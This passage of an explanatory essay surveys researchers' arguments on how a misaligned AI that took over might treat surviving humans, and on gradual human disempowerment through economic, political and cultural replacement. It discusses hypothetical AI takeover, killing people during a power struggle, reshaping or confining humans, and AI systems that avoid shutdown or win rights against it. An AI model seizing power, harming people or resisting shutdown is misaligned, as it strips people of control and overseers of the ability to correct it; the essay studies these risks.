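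The possibility that an AI would want to harm people adds a 4% risk of extinction. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system might develop peculiar preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably care about something less specific than the people alive at the time.

Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself adds a 5% risk of extinction. If expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average. He thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people because it would have more trouble securing victory. Commenters on the Redwood Research notes thought he was too optimistic, since people who plan a coup usually want a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that mass killing also provokes a stronger response, and that an AI able to build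 up power gradually might not need to kill people.

The three extinction risks (15%, 4% and 5%) add up to 24%, roughly the 25% mentioned earlier. Including deaths in worlds where the species survives, the expected death toll is about half of all living people. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the extinction risk from expansion, which had been 15%, to perhaps 25%. If the other two figures stayed the same, the total extinction risk would be about a third.

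These are one author's guesses, and the conclusion depends most on the number he starts with. Replacing his 85% with the roughly 12% that the more pessimistic commenter would allow lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from 68% to about 10%. Christiano's guesses from 2023, which he told readers to treat as having "0.5 significant figures", are closer to Greenblatt's. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which again implies about even odds of mass death if a takeover happens. This agreement adds little support, since Christiano and Greenblatt reason in much the same way.

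Greenblatt's percentages apply only if misaligned AI systems take over, so they don't measure the overall risk of dying from AI. They also don't cover gradual disempowerment, which might never meet his definition of takeover.

Greenblatt's survivors keep their own minds, because he counts forced rewiring as death. He also counts scanning people without their consent as death, unless they would accept it on reflection. But someone with an intact mind and no influence over anything outside a shelter still counts as a survivor.

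### Good lives on a sliver of the universe

Nesov expects survivors to do better than that. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be short of matter and energy but not of skill. It could use whatever resources it set aside for humanity as well as physics allows. The machinery to keep people healthy, safe and free to pursue their own projects would need only a fraction of those resources. On this view, people could live extremely well even though they would have very little of the universe.

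Nesov argues that people's treatment of animals doesn't count against this. People keep billions of factory-farmed animals in miserable conditions because they extract something of value from them. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no comparable reason to make their lives bad. People also let species die out because saving them is expensive, hard to coordinate or dangerous, but none of these would be an obstacle for a sufficiently powerful AI. He compares the AI's position to that of humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if protecting them was safe and took very few resources.

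The comparison assumes that the AI has at least that much goodwill. Nesov says his argument fails without it, and suggests that training on human writing or partly successful safety work might produce it. The goodwill would also have to last as AI systems changed and built successors.

One commenter doubted that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. Leaving enough sunlight for the Earth would take about as small a share of the resources of an AI that enclosed the Sun as a few dollars would of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't hand a few dollars to everyone who could use them. Nesov answered that a billionaire faces far more requests than he could ever meet, while humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case that an AI would have the resources to help. He added that there is a good deal of philanthropy anyway.

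Another commenter called the outcome fragile, arguing that humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would share power if it valued them slightly more. But on Greenblatt's figures, the range of concern between these two outcomes looks wide. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people could probably keep them alive, and one willing to devote a thousandth would still keep 99.9% for itself. The second cares a million times as much as the first, but in both cases humans survive and hold almost none of the power. This helps explain why Nesov treats disempowerment without extinction as a likely outcome.

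Nesov's standard of survival is much looser than Greenblatt's, though. By "the future of humanity" he means everything that develops out of present human civilisation, which might include few biological humans or none. He accepts that a superintelligence willing to give humanity very few resources could let everyone now living die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Nesov would still count this as a future for humanity, but Greenblatt would call it extinction because he excludes humans who have no real continuity with the people alive today.

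Nesov thinks that people who survive would still lose some of what matters. They would have too few resources to ever grow to match the strongest AI systems. In the very distant future, when usable energy begins to run out everywhere, their small share would limit how long they and their civilisation could last. He calls this disempowerment permanent because other minds would already own the physical matter, so neither a clever government nor better technology could reverse it.

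People in this position might still run their own lives. Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that a superintelligence wouldn't make human decisions meaningless just by predicting them or carrying them out, any more than the laws of physics do. A commenter suspected that people would instead lose their agency by deferring to the AI until they no longer had the skill to decide for themselves. Even if Nesov is right, the agency he describes covers people's own affairs and gives them no say over the AI systems that decide how large their allotment is.

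None of the three claims that humanity would keep control. Greenblatt writes that survivors of a takeover would be disempowered and that the future would probably be much less good. Christiano describes a takeover as humanity giving up control over its destiny. In 2023 he estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people die in that period.

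Nesov argues that if AI systems would give humanity a small part of the universe within ten years, people could instead wait, even for 1,000 years, and perhaps keep far more of it. He therefore favours a lasting pause on building such systems, although he thinks they might well let people live.

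## The case that slight concern would not preserve people as they want to live

Greenblatt, Christiano and Nesov base their argument mainly on how few resources an AI would need to keep people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that how the AI uses those resources matters more than the amount. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI that set aside a billionth of the universe for humanity could use it in many ways, very few of which people would want. They write that to give humanity anything, the AI must care about people "in precisely the right way", even if only a tiny amount.

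Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two kinds of partial success. Developers might give an AI all human values but with a low weight, so that it devotes a small share of its resources to them and people get a good future on a small scale. Or developers might give it only some human values, and the result could be bad however much weight those values carry. For example, they imagine an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost certainly stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

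An AI's good conduct today doesn't show which kind of success its developers have had, because a system that acts kindly 95% of the time may do so for reasons that hold only while its options are limited.

### How other preferences bend a weak one

Many people who love nature would, given the technology, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive, or would at least give the hosts an anaesthetic. Their wish to preserve nature is sincere, but they also dislike suffering, so they would preserve an edited version. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve people would also want to change them.

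A small calculation shows how this could happen (the figures are invented). Let *K*(*x*) be how well option *x* satisfies the AI's concern for people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *w* be the weight of that concern and *O*(*x*) the value of the option to all the AI's other preferences. The AI picks the option with the highest

*w* × *K*(*x*) + *O*(*x*).

If everything the AI could ever gain is worth a billion units, a concern worth a millionth of that has a *w* of 1,000. The resources humanity uses up are worth a billionth of the total, or 1 unit.

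| What the AI does | Concern for people | Other preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people as they are | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Alters people to suit its tastes | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Lets people die and uses the resources | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This AI's concern is a thousand times stronger than it needs to be to keep humanity alive, but the AI still alters everyone. If *w* were 10,000, it would leave people alone, because that would score 10,000 and altering them would score 9,200. But this works only because the AI counts the alteration as a loss. If it thought altered people satisfied its concern just as well, altering them would score 200 more than leaving them alone, whatever the value of *w*. If it instead counted any change that people object to as a complete failure, altering them would score only 200, and even the weaker concern would be enough to protect them. The outcome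 therefore depends more on what *K* measures than on the size of *w*.

The example assumes that the AI has some other preference about what people are like, because all the resources involved are worth 1 unit and saving them could never be worth 200. An AI with no other preferences about people would have little reason to interfere with them. But if training gave it a liking for human freedom, training could easily have given it other preferences about people too. Christiano argues that a mind with many loosely related concerns would probably have a kind one, and the same argument suggests that it would probably also have one that leads it to meddle.

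A commenter raised a similar point with Christiano, asking why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of pleasure in exercising arbitrary power over others. Christiano answered that an AI might well care about humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. He was arguing only against the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to keep them alive.

### Three ways to survive without choosing

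Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples in which an AI does something like caring about people, and three of them show different ways people could lose agency.

In one scenario, the AI preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to its liking. Humans continue to exist, possibly healthy and happy, so the species-level survival floor holds, although many of these people would be dead by Greenblatt's definition. They may even make choices that take effect, but they have lost any say over the desires behind those choices. Asking them whether they were satisfied would reveal nothing, because the AI could have made them satisfied.

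In another scenario, an AI governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest. The AI does not alter people's minds, and at first they might notice little, because many of them already accept its rules. But they lose the power to change course later. An AI that had fixed Britain's values in the 1820s would have kept slavery in the colonies and denied women the vote, with few objections from most of the people then in charge.

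In the remaining example, the AI lets humanity grow and change but steers the changes towards its own peculiar tastes. People keep their bodies, their laws and customs can develop, and each generation may believe that it chose its own direction. But over time people turn into something their ancestors would not have wanted to become. This loss is the hardest to detect, because parents and teachers also shape what people want, and there would be nobody outside the AI's influence to compare them with.

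People can also lose their agency when the AI doesn't interfere with them. In another example, it copies everyone's brain into a simulated world and then doesn't intervene, and the first people to master the simulation become its permanent dictators.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are "examples" and "aren't predictions". They expect that an AI would never start down such a path, and that if it did, it would take a much stranger route. Even if a young AI preferred that free people get what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly doubt that the preference would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. They forecast extinction, though Soares wrote in his exchange with Christiano that he wasn't sure he would go above 90% confidence. The discussion also moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

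### Zoo animals

Soares made the same argument in reply to Greenblatt's notes on deaths from AI takeover. He was glad that they seemed to agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humanity as "something like zoo animals". He thought the AI's other preferences would probably distort any weak preference it had about humans, and that the people now alive probably wouldn't be what it liked best. Even if they were, he didn't expect a good outcome.

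Greenblatt has in mind proportional concern, a willingness to spend a small share of whatever the AI has. In the calculation above, this makes *w* large enough to outweigh the resources people use. But it determines only how much the AI would spend, not what *K* measures, so the AI could spend that share on keeping people as zoos keep animals.

He comes closer to answering Soares when he describes what a slightly kind AI would care about. He imagines humans who have kept control of their future meeting aliens who want to go on living on their own planet, and he doubts the humans would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. He calls this respecting the actual preferences of existing intelligent agents. He also thinks it would be fairly natural for a slightly kind AI not to upload people who regard uploading as death, unless it had no better option.

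One critic replied that this kind of respect is a very narrow target, and that if we had good reason to expect it, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans have some of it. He thinks AI systems are reasonably likely to end up with a little of it too, even if developers make only as much effort as is commercially convenient.

Another critic doubted that humans fully respect others' preferences. The critic imagined a planet of conscious beings whose ordinary moral view is that the best future is to build a machine that turns everything into paperclips, including themselves and their children. They would strongly object to anyone who stopped them, but many humans would probably want to step in anyway, if only for the children. Human respect for others' preferences seems to have limits that come from human values, and an AI's respect would be limited by its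 own values.

### Asking the people concerned

By "kindness", Christiano meant caring about what weaker beings actually want, enough to spend at least a tiny share of one's resources on it. Soares called this *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, those now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings who understood friendship. He also guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes.

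His explanation resembles the second row of the table. An agent can fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if it prefers something slightly different. A human helper who improves the fish is still recognisably kind, but the fish don't get the future they wanted.

Christiano thinks ordinary people trying to help some creatures would ask them first, and would drop the plan and try something else if the creatures hated it. He suspects that some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, might press on even if the beneficiaries thought the plan as bad as murder. On this view, an agent can avoid the worst mistakes without a detailed theory of human welfare, because it can consult the people concerned.

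Christiano imagines a weaker species discussing the humans about to arrive. One member hopes that the humans, who gain nothing from killing the species, will let it carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live and will impose changes as bad as death. Christiano finds the first prediction more sensible. He says that respecting someone's preferences in practice often involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination. If he is right, the kind of concern that keeps people alive would usually also protect some of their agency.

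Soares answered that people can come to harm without ever objecting. Their preferences are not very consistent, so they might approve each step of a long series and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. His example was teenagers who hold foolish philosophies and might permanently commit themselves to one if they had the power. In the book's supplement, an AI grants any wish within a small budget of matter and energy, and humanity dies out the first time somebody wishes for it. If the AI keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, all but the most careful still ruin their own minds or lives.

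"What people want" might mean what they ask for, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky calls a version of the last *coherent extrapolated volition*. Soares thinks a powerful helper would need something like it, but that AI systems are much less likely to care about it than about satisfying preferences in some sense. The problem arises even with a baby, because an AI that wanted to satisfy the baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let it grow up.

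Christiano replied that an AI doesn't have to go that far to avoid doing something people consider as bad as death. Another participant asked why a helper worried about ruining the aliens wouldn't leave them alone and grant them no new powers. That would solve the problem of reckless wishes, but not the problem of the dictators in the simulated world. Soares argues persuasively that granting wishes is a poor way to look after people, but Christiano's argument requires only a helper that stops when people object and doesn't give them the means to destroy themselves.

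### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that this kind of respect would last even if an AI started with it. He expects that a mind that became far more powerful would rethink its concepts, and that "the preferences of existing weak agents" would no longer hold together as one concept. The AI might see no reason to favour people who are already alive over other minds it could create. Or it might extend its concern to an idealised human that most living people would barely recognise.

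Habryka compared the AI to modern people looking back at ancient religion. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that we do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We stopped thinking in those terms without feeling that we had become cruel to them. He expects that an AI could likewise stop thinking in terms of what humans want without feeling that it had given up any of its values.

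Greenblatt objected that this reasoning seems to imply that humans, after enough thought, would let humanity die out to free resources for other things. He found that implausible and expected most humans or aliens to want to preserve existing beings who wished to go on living. Christiano also doubted that reflection would remove 99% of people's kindness to those who already exist. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and refuse to change itself that way. Habryka replied that the result would horrify him but not the AI. He said that many people sincerely reason their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and that he finds their reasoning deeply horrifying.

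The comparison with the gods has a weakness. A mind may abandon a concept when it learns that nothing fits it, but people exist, and they can still tell the AI that they want to be left alone after it has revised its philosophy. The AI could still decide that such requests don't matter much.

### Niceness and boundaries

Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of power Bales borrowed, gives an account of human niceness that supports part of Christiano's position. He thinks its central feature is responding directly to others' preferences. If aliens don't want to die, a nice agent treats that as a reason in itself not to kill them, whatever it thinks of their way of life. It also helps them on their own terms when it can easily do so.

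Carlsmith connects this with respect for boundaries. He imagines a community of law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips. A tolerant neighbour may think this wasteful but leaves them alone, because how they use their property is their business. He calls a wish to control such things a *meddling preference*. An AI that would gain 200 units by altering people has such a preference. If it were nice in Carlsmith's sense, it could have this preference without acting on it.

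But Carlsmith also accepts that serious harm, such as torture or child abuse, can justify crossing a boundary. An AI with a different idea of harm could use the same exception to interfere a great deal, much as nature lovers would interfere with parasites. He does not claim that AI systems will be nice, or that many kinds of mind would arrive at this ethic. He also thinks niceness may not be enough for a good future, because love and joy could vanish from a world where everyone respected each other's property.

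### Aiming at something other than perfect values

The demand for precision applies most strongly to an AI that reshapes the world according to its own long-term goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that such goals must be "exactly right", or at least give real weight to something that is. He thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions without resisting shutdown or seizing power. This system chooses actions based on whether they fit its instructions, and it doesn't need its own picture of the best future.

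He argues that this aim tolerates more error. Software that sorts photographs can recognise cats reliably even though it works strangely and makes mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI might have a motive slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs in certain cases. That is dangerous only if the AI meets a case where the difference leads it to do something catastrophic. An AI with odd motives could therefore still refuse to take power in every situation it encounters.

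Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, doesn't consider the plan safe. Developers will want some systems to pursue long-term results, and a system told not to lie may find a way to take power without lying. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to count on AI systems with alien drives and greater-than-human intelligence to turn down chances to gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI's willingness to accept correction matters more than whether it has exactly the right values, but they think that willingness would be hard to maintain as the AI became more capable.

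Carlsmith's error tolerance protects agency by leaving people able to give instructions and correct mistakes. It does not help people once an AI has taken over, when they would depend on whatever that AI happened to care about.

### Concern for survival and concern for choices

For those people, it matters whether an agent that cares about someone's survival normally cares about their choices too. The only evidence is human behaviour, and it is mixed. One commenter noted that people often work hard to save an endangered species while doing almost nothing to give individual animals what they want. But animals can't explain their objections, and Christiano's argument concerns beings who can.

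People who say they want to help can hear a clear objection and carry on. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canadian authorities and churches sent Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Many of the people responsible believed they were helping. Parents protested, but the schools stayed open for generations. The authorities also had other motives, including control of land, so this isn't a pure case of kindness.

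Christiano thinks that caring about someone ordinarily includes listening to such objections, so an AI that cared enough to keep people alive would probably leave them some control over their lives. Soares thinks that only one particular kind of caring includes this, and that even humans may not have it and AI systems are unlikely to acquire it by accident.

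## The case that people can lose control while everyone wants them to survive

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about how an AI that had already taken power would treat the survivors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could gradually lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system plotted against anyone and nobody wanted humans to die. Companies, governments and individuals would keep replacing people with machines, usually because the machines did the job better or more cheaply.

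They argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work, taxes and attention, so they have a reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content even when nobody is voting on it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference version of the paper, considers the objection that new technology has usually made people better off. It answers that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation, and that this need will fade as machines become able to do almost everything people do. Votes and purchases would then have less influence too.

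### What economies, states and cultures need from people

A bakery pays its bakers because it can't make bread without them. The bakers spend their wages, and other firms compete to sell them what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 68% of gross domestic product, the total value of what the country produces, in recent figures. Workers receive about 60% of national income on broad measures, though a narrower official series for businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in 2025. So most production depends on what people choose to buy, and much of the money they spend comes from work.

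A bakery that buys a machine no longer has to pay its bakers or worry that they will strike. The bakers can still refuse to buy things, but that costs the seller only what they would have spent. If AI-run firms mostly buy chips, electricity and one another's services, the economy can keep growing while making less of what ordinary people want. People also earn income from property, including the machines. But if labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 10%, half of that income would move from workers to owners, and people without property would have very little influence over what firms produce.

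States depend on their citizens' income too. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. A government funded this way loses money when people fall ill, emigrate or stop working, so it has a reason to provide schools and hospitals even if its officials don't care about the people who use them. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results.

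Some oil-producing states are a rough precedent, since they tax their citizens little and give them little say in government, though political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens representation. Norway produces a great deal of oil and is firmly democratic, perhaps partly because it was a democracy before it found any, so good institutions may survive a change in where a state gets its money. But Norway still needs its people for nearly all other work, and no state has yet been able to manage without its people's labor.

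Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a custom that quickly ruined everyone who took it up would run out of followers, though harmful habits such as smoking can spread. AI systems can write songs, recommend them and discuss them with one another, and they can provide company for people who would otherwise have spent the evening with friends. Ideas could then spread widely without benefiting any person.

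This part of the case seems weaker than the other two, because people would still choose what to watch and read. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one sceptic doubted that media would evolve to favour disempowerment, and couldn't see how AI-made content would leave everyone completely fooled about the world. But a slower bias in culture might be enough. GideonF (2025) suggests in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that AI systems that avoid being switched off have longer to contribute to culture, so views that favour leaving them on could gradually become more common.

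### How losses in one system speed losses in the others

People who lose influence in the economy might turn to politics, for example by voting for a law that requires firms to keep human staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. If these companies defeated the law, they could replace more staff and would have more money for the next campaign. The government would also collect more of its revenue from them, giving it more reason to take their side.

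A small calculation shows how much these links could matter (the figures are invented). Suppose people lose 1% of their remaining influence over each system every year. After 50 years they have 61% left. Now suppose that losses in the other two systems speed things up, so that when people have lost a share *L* of their influence there, the yearly loss is

1% + 5% × *L*.

After ten years, people keep 88% of their influence instead of 90%, but after 50 years they keep 24% instead of 61%. A government that had studied only the first decade might not notice the links.

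Competition adds to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who resist replacing people will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Suppose two companies start at the same size, but one lets its human directors veto its AI systems' decisions, and waiting for them slows its growth to 8% a year while the other grows at 10%. After 30 years, the cautious company is ten times its original size, but its share of the two companies' combined business has fallen from 50% to 37%, and after a century it is 14%. "Lose their place" may be too strong, because a company can fall behind for a very long time without closing, but its directors have a say over less and less of the economy.

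### Relative disempowerment

Like the cautious company, whole populations could grow richer while their share shrinks, which is called relative disempowerment. Suppose people control 90 units of an economy of 100, and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody in particular control the other 10. The economy then grows to 10,000 units, and people control 500 of them. They are more than five times richer, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%.

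If things such as medicine, travel and entertainment became cheaper, people with five times their former wealth could buy at least five times as much of them. But some things are in limited supply and go to the highest bidder. A town might want to keep a meadow that an AI-run company wants for a data centre. The town has five times its former wealth, but the company might have nearly a thousand times as much as before. The same applies to lobbying, lawsuits and advertising, where the effect of a budget depends on how much the other side spends. People could therefore become much richer and still lose disputes they would once have won.

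The usual statistics would not reveal this loss of control. Incomes and life expectancy would rise, and most people might say in surveys that they were satisfied. The loss would show up only when people tried to change something important and failed, and comfortable people may rarely try. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually lead to extinction or something similar, but this kind of disempowerment is possible even if they are wrong.

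### Three hundred decisions that endanger nobody

Suppose a country makes 300 decisions, each of which gives an AI system a job that people used to do. An early one lets it set hospital rotas, a later one lets it assess benefit claims, and one of the last lets it draft the national budget. For illustration, assume that each decision removes 1% of the influence people still have, and that none changes anyone's chance of dying. The share of influence left at the end is

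0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Half of it has gone after 69 decisions.

An agent with only a survival floor would approve all 300 decisions, because none of them changes the risk of extinction. Keeping a running total of the added risk wouldn't help, because the total would stay at zero. It would help if each decision added 0.005 percentage points of extinction risk. An agent that judged each decision separately might then approve every one, while an agent that kept a total would reach a 1% limit at the 200th.

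A rule about influence could also fail if it applied to each decision separately. For example, a rule against any decision that removes more than 2% of people's influence would allow all 300. To protect people, the rule would have to limit the total loss, and somebody would have to track that total across ministries and companies that may know little about one another's decisions.

The example treats influence as a single quantity, when a person might gain influence over their own work and lose it over the government. It also assumes that every decision matters equally. If each decision removed 0.1% instead of 1%, people would keep 74% of their influence. Most importantly, it assumes that losses are never reversed. If people later took back half of the 300 jobs, along with the influence that went with them, they would have about 22% left, and if they took back all 300, they would have lost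 nothing. The argument therefore depends on why people would not take the jobs back.

### Why people might not take the decisions back

GideonF's post is an attempt to answer that question. It assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, that the systems do roughly what their owners want, and that people can have superhuman advisers that don't scheme against them. It describes eight ways people could still lose control permanently. Four of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* mentored the project, and GideonF published the post as an interim summary to invite criticism. It is therefore better read as a list of possibilities than as independent support.

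People might come to depend on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would be a catastrophe. A survival floor could then stop people from taking back control. Suppose that the limit is again 1%, and that leaving AI systems in charge of food, water and medicine carries an extinction risk of 0.4%. If suddenly switching them off would cause enough chaos to raise the risk to 3%, the floor rules it out. The same floor allowed each step that made people dependent, because no single step endangered anyone. A gradual return to human control might still meet the limit if people had kept the skills and equipment for it.

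People might also give up the off switch on purpose. Owners could grow attached to AI systems or come to believe that the systems have moral rights. A legislature could grant AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, and a constitution could make that right very hard to repeal. Owners could also want to use the switch but hope that their rivals would use theirs first. Suppose two companies would both prefer that humans run both of them. If one shuts down its AI managers while the other keeps them, the first loses most of its customers. Each therefore waits for the other, unless they can make an agreement and check that both keep it.

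Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) proposes a mechanism that begins with short-sighted government. AI systems that decide what people see favour whatever attracts attention, so governments spend their money on visible crises and neglect prevention. For example, a ministry might repeatedly move its flood forecasters to emergency relief until the best of them leave. Human discussion then looks like a slow and unreliable way to make decisions, so the ministry lets an AI system make more of them, and its staff get even less practice. Eventually none of the staff can tell whether the system's advice is good. The system may also keep pursuing the values people gave it decades earlier, after the public has changed its mind.

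Sahoo puts the central part of this into an equation. Let *C* be people's capacity to question and change what AI systems recommend, and *D* the share of decisions that people delegate. Let *U* be 1 in a year when people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Then next year's capacity is

*C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *U*).

If people delegate everything and never practise, they lose 17% of their capacity each year and have about 3.5% left after 18 years. If they delegate everything but keep practising, they lose 8% a year and have about 22% left after the same period. If they delegate half and keep practising, they have 48% left. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as public registers where people can contest decisions.

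These dates should carry little weight. The equation has no term that lets capacity increase, so it assumes much of the irreversibility it is meant to explain. The rates come from loosely related research on outsourcing and the loss of skills. For the effect of disuse, Sahoo cites, among other works, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd source for estimating how fast institutions lose capacity. Still, people who stop making decisions plausibly become worse at making them. To counter this, Sahoo recommends protecting budgets for prevention and requiring humans to deliberate over some major choices themselves, even though both would waste time and money. He also warns that a procedure for contesting decisions can do harm if it makes the system look accountable while almost every challenge fails.

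### Honest advisers

Several critics doubt that people would let this happen if they had trustworthy AI advisers. For example, a mayor could ask her adviser whether residents would still have a say in ten years if an AI system ran the planning department. An honest adviser would tell her if the answer was no, and could suggest a better arrangement or help her negotiate one with neighbouring towns. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic doubted that the kind of failure the paper describes is plausible if developers can align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost.

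Another commenter, who could see both sides, summarized the pessimistic reply as a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that does what unwise people want will not make them wise. The mayor may want short queues at the planning office now and control over the town later, and she may not be able to have both. Her adviser can change which she seems to prefer by drawing her attention to one or the other. If she later regrets her choice, the adviser may still have obeyed her by serving one of her wishes at the expense of another.

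Developers could build advisers that give more weight to what people would want after careful thought. But the commenter pointed out that such advisers would change people by design, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping them in control. The developers might also be no wiser than anyone else. The commenter did not take a side.

A third participant argued that ignoring good advice leads to a one-time loss. People who didn't listen would lose their influence over the future, but those who did would keep theirs, so humanity's influence wouldn't fall to zero. If only 1% of people listened, human influence might fall to a hundredth of what it was, and the listeners could then help others take advice. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity would lose all influence, but it is less reassuring for the other 99%, who would have lost their say.

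Good advice may also be of limited use to someone acting alone. An honest adviser might tell a company that everyone would be better off if all firms kept human vetoes, but that it will lose customers if it is the only one to do so. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers. One commenter on LessWrong found it hard to tell where Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper the essay discusses, disagreed with their critics. They might doubt that everyone would get an AI representative, or they might think that such representatives wouldn't be enough. Governments could address the first problem by giving everyone a representative, but the second would also require agreements that the representatives could negotiate and enforce. Kulveit and colleagues say that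 aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Power in a few human hands

Some critics accept much of the argument but expect a small group of people to end up with the power. Companies today mostly serve their shareholders' interests, even though shareholders often know little about the companies they own. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expected AI-run companies to do the same. The commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop wasting resources on AI projects while people starved. To be convinced, the commenter wanted at least a rough scenario in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human endorsed.

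One of the paper's authors replied that he could picture serious disempowerment even if AI systems were fairly honest and at first had no strong legal rights, and even if there was no global war. He expected the restriction on AI rights to fail first. He also agreed that the paper had not said enough about how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of an AI takeover. He said gradual disempowerment interested him partly because he thought it made a takeover more likely. His reply did not provide the step-by-step story the critic wanted. The claim that ordinary people could lose most of their influence therefore seems better supported than the claim that every human would.

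Most people would be in a similar position either way, since a few thousand owners who no longer needed anyone else could leave the rest comfortable but unable to influence policy. One participant in the discussion guessed that there was around a 40% chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. That estimate doesn't distinguish between the two endings.

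It still matters who holds the power, because human owners can die, quarrel, change their minds or face a revolt, and any of these could give other people a chance to recover some influence. But GideonF points out that a small group could also pass its power on to AI systems. A dictator might trust an AI successor more than any human heir, for example, or want it to preserve his religion after his death. Such a handover might be easier when fewer people hold power.

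David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, questioned whether any of this was new. Even now, he wrote, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular company to turn off a data centre. Power is already in few hands, and he thought AI had little to do with it so far. David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, disagreed about AI's role but leaned towards seeing gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant. If Krueger is right, existing tools such as competition law and limits on political spending might already help. But those tools have only ever worked in societies that needed their people, so their record is a poor guide if Duvenaud is right.

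### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies fight back. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback between the economy, the state and culture, but only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks this treats people as onlookers. He expects some groups to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it, and others to organise against it because they have lost work or freedom. People who feel a freedom is threatened often try hard to restore it, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

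He also doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger traditions of protecting workers, while China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. A country that handed over less to AI could show others that there was an alternative. But like the cautious company, it could fall behind, because its share of the world economy would shrink if its caution slowed its growth.

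Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also mentions the Hollywood writers' union, whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI. The writers had leverage because the studios couldn't make new scripted shows without them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less.

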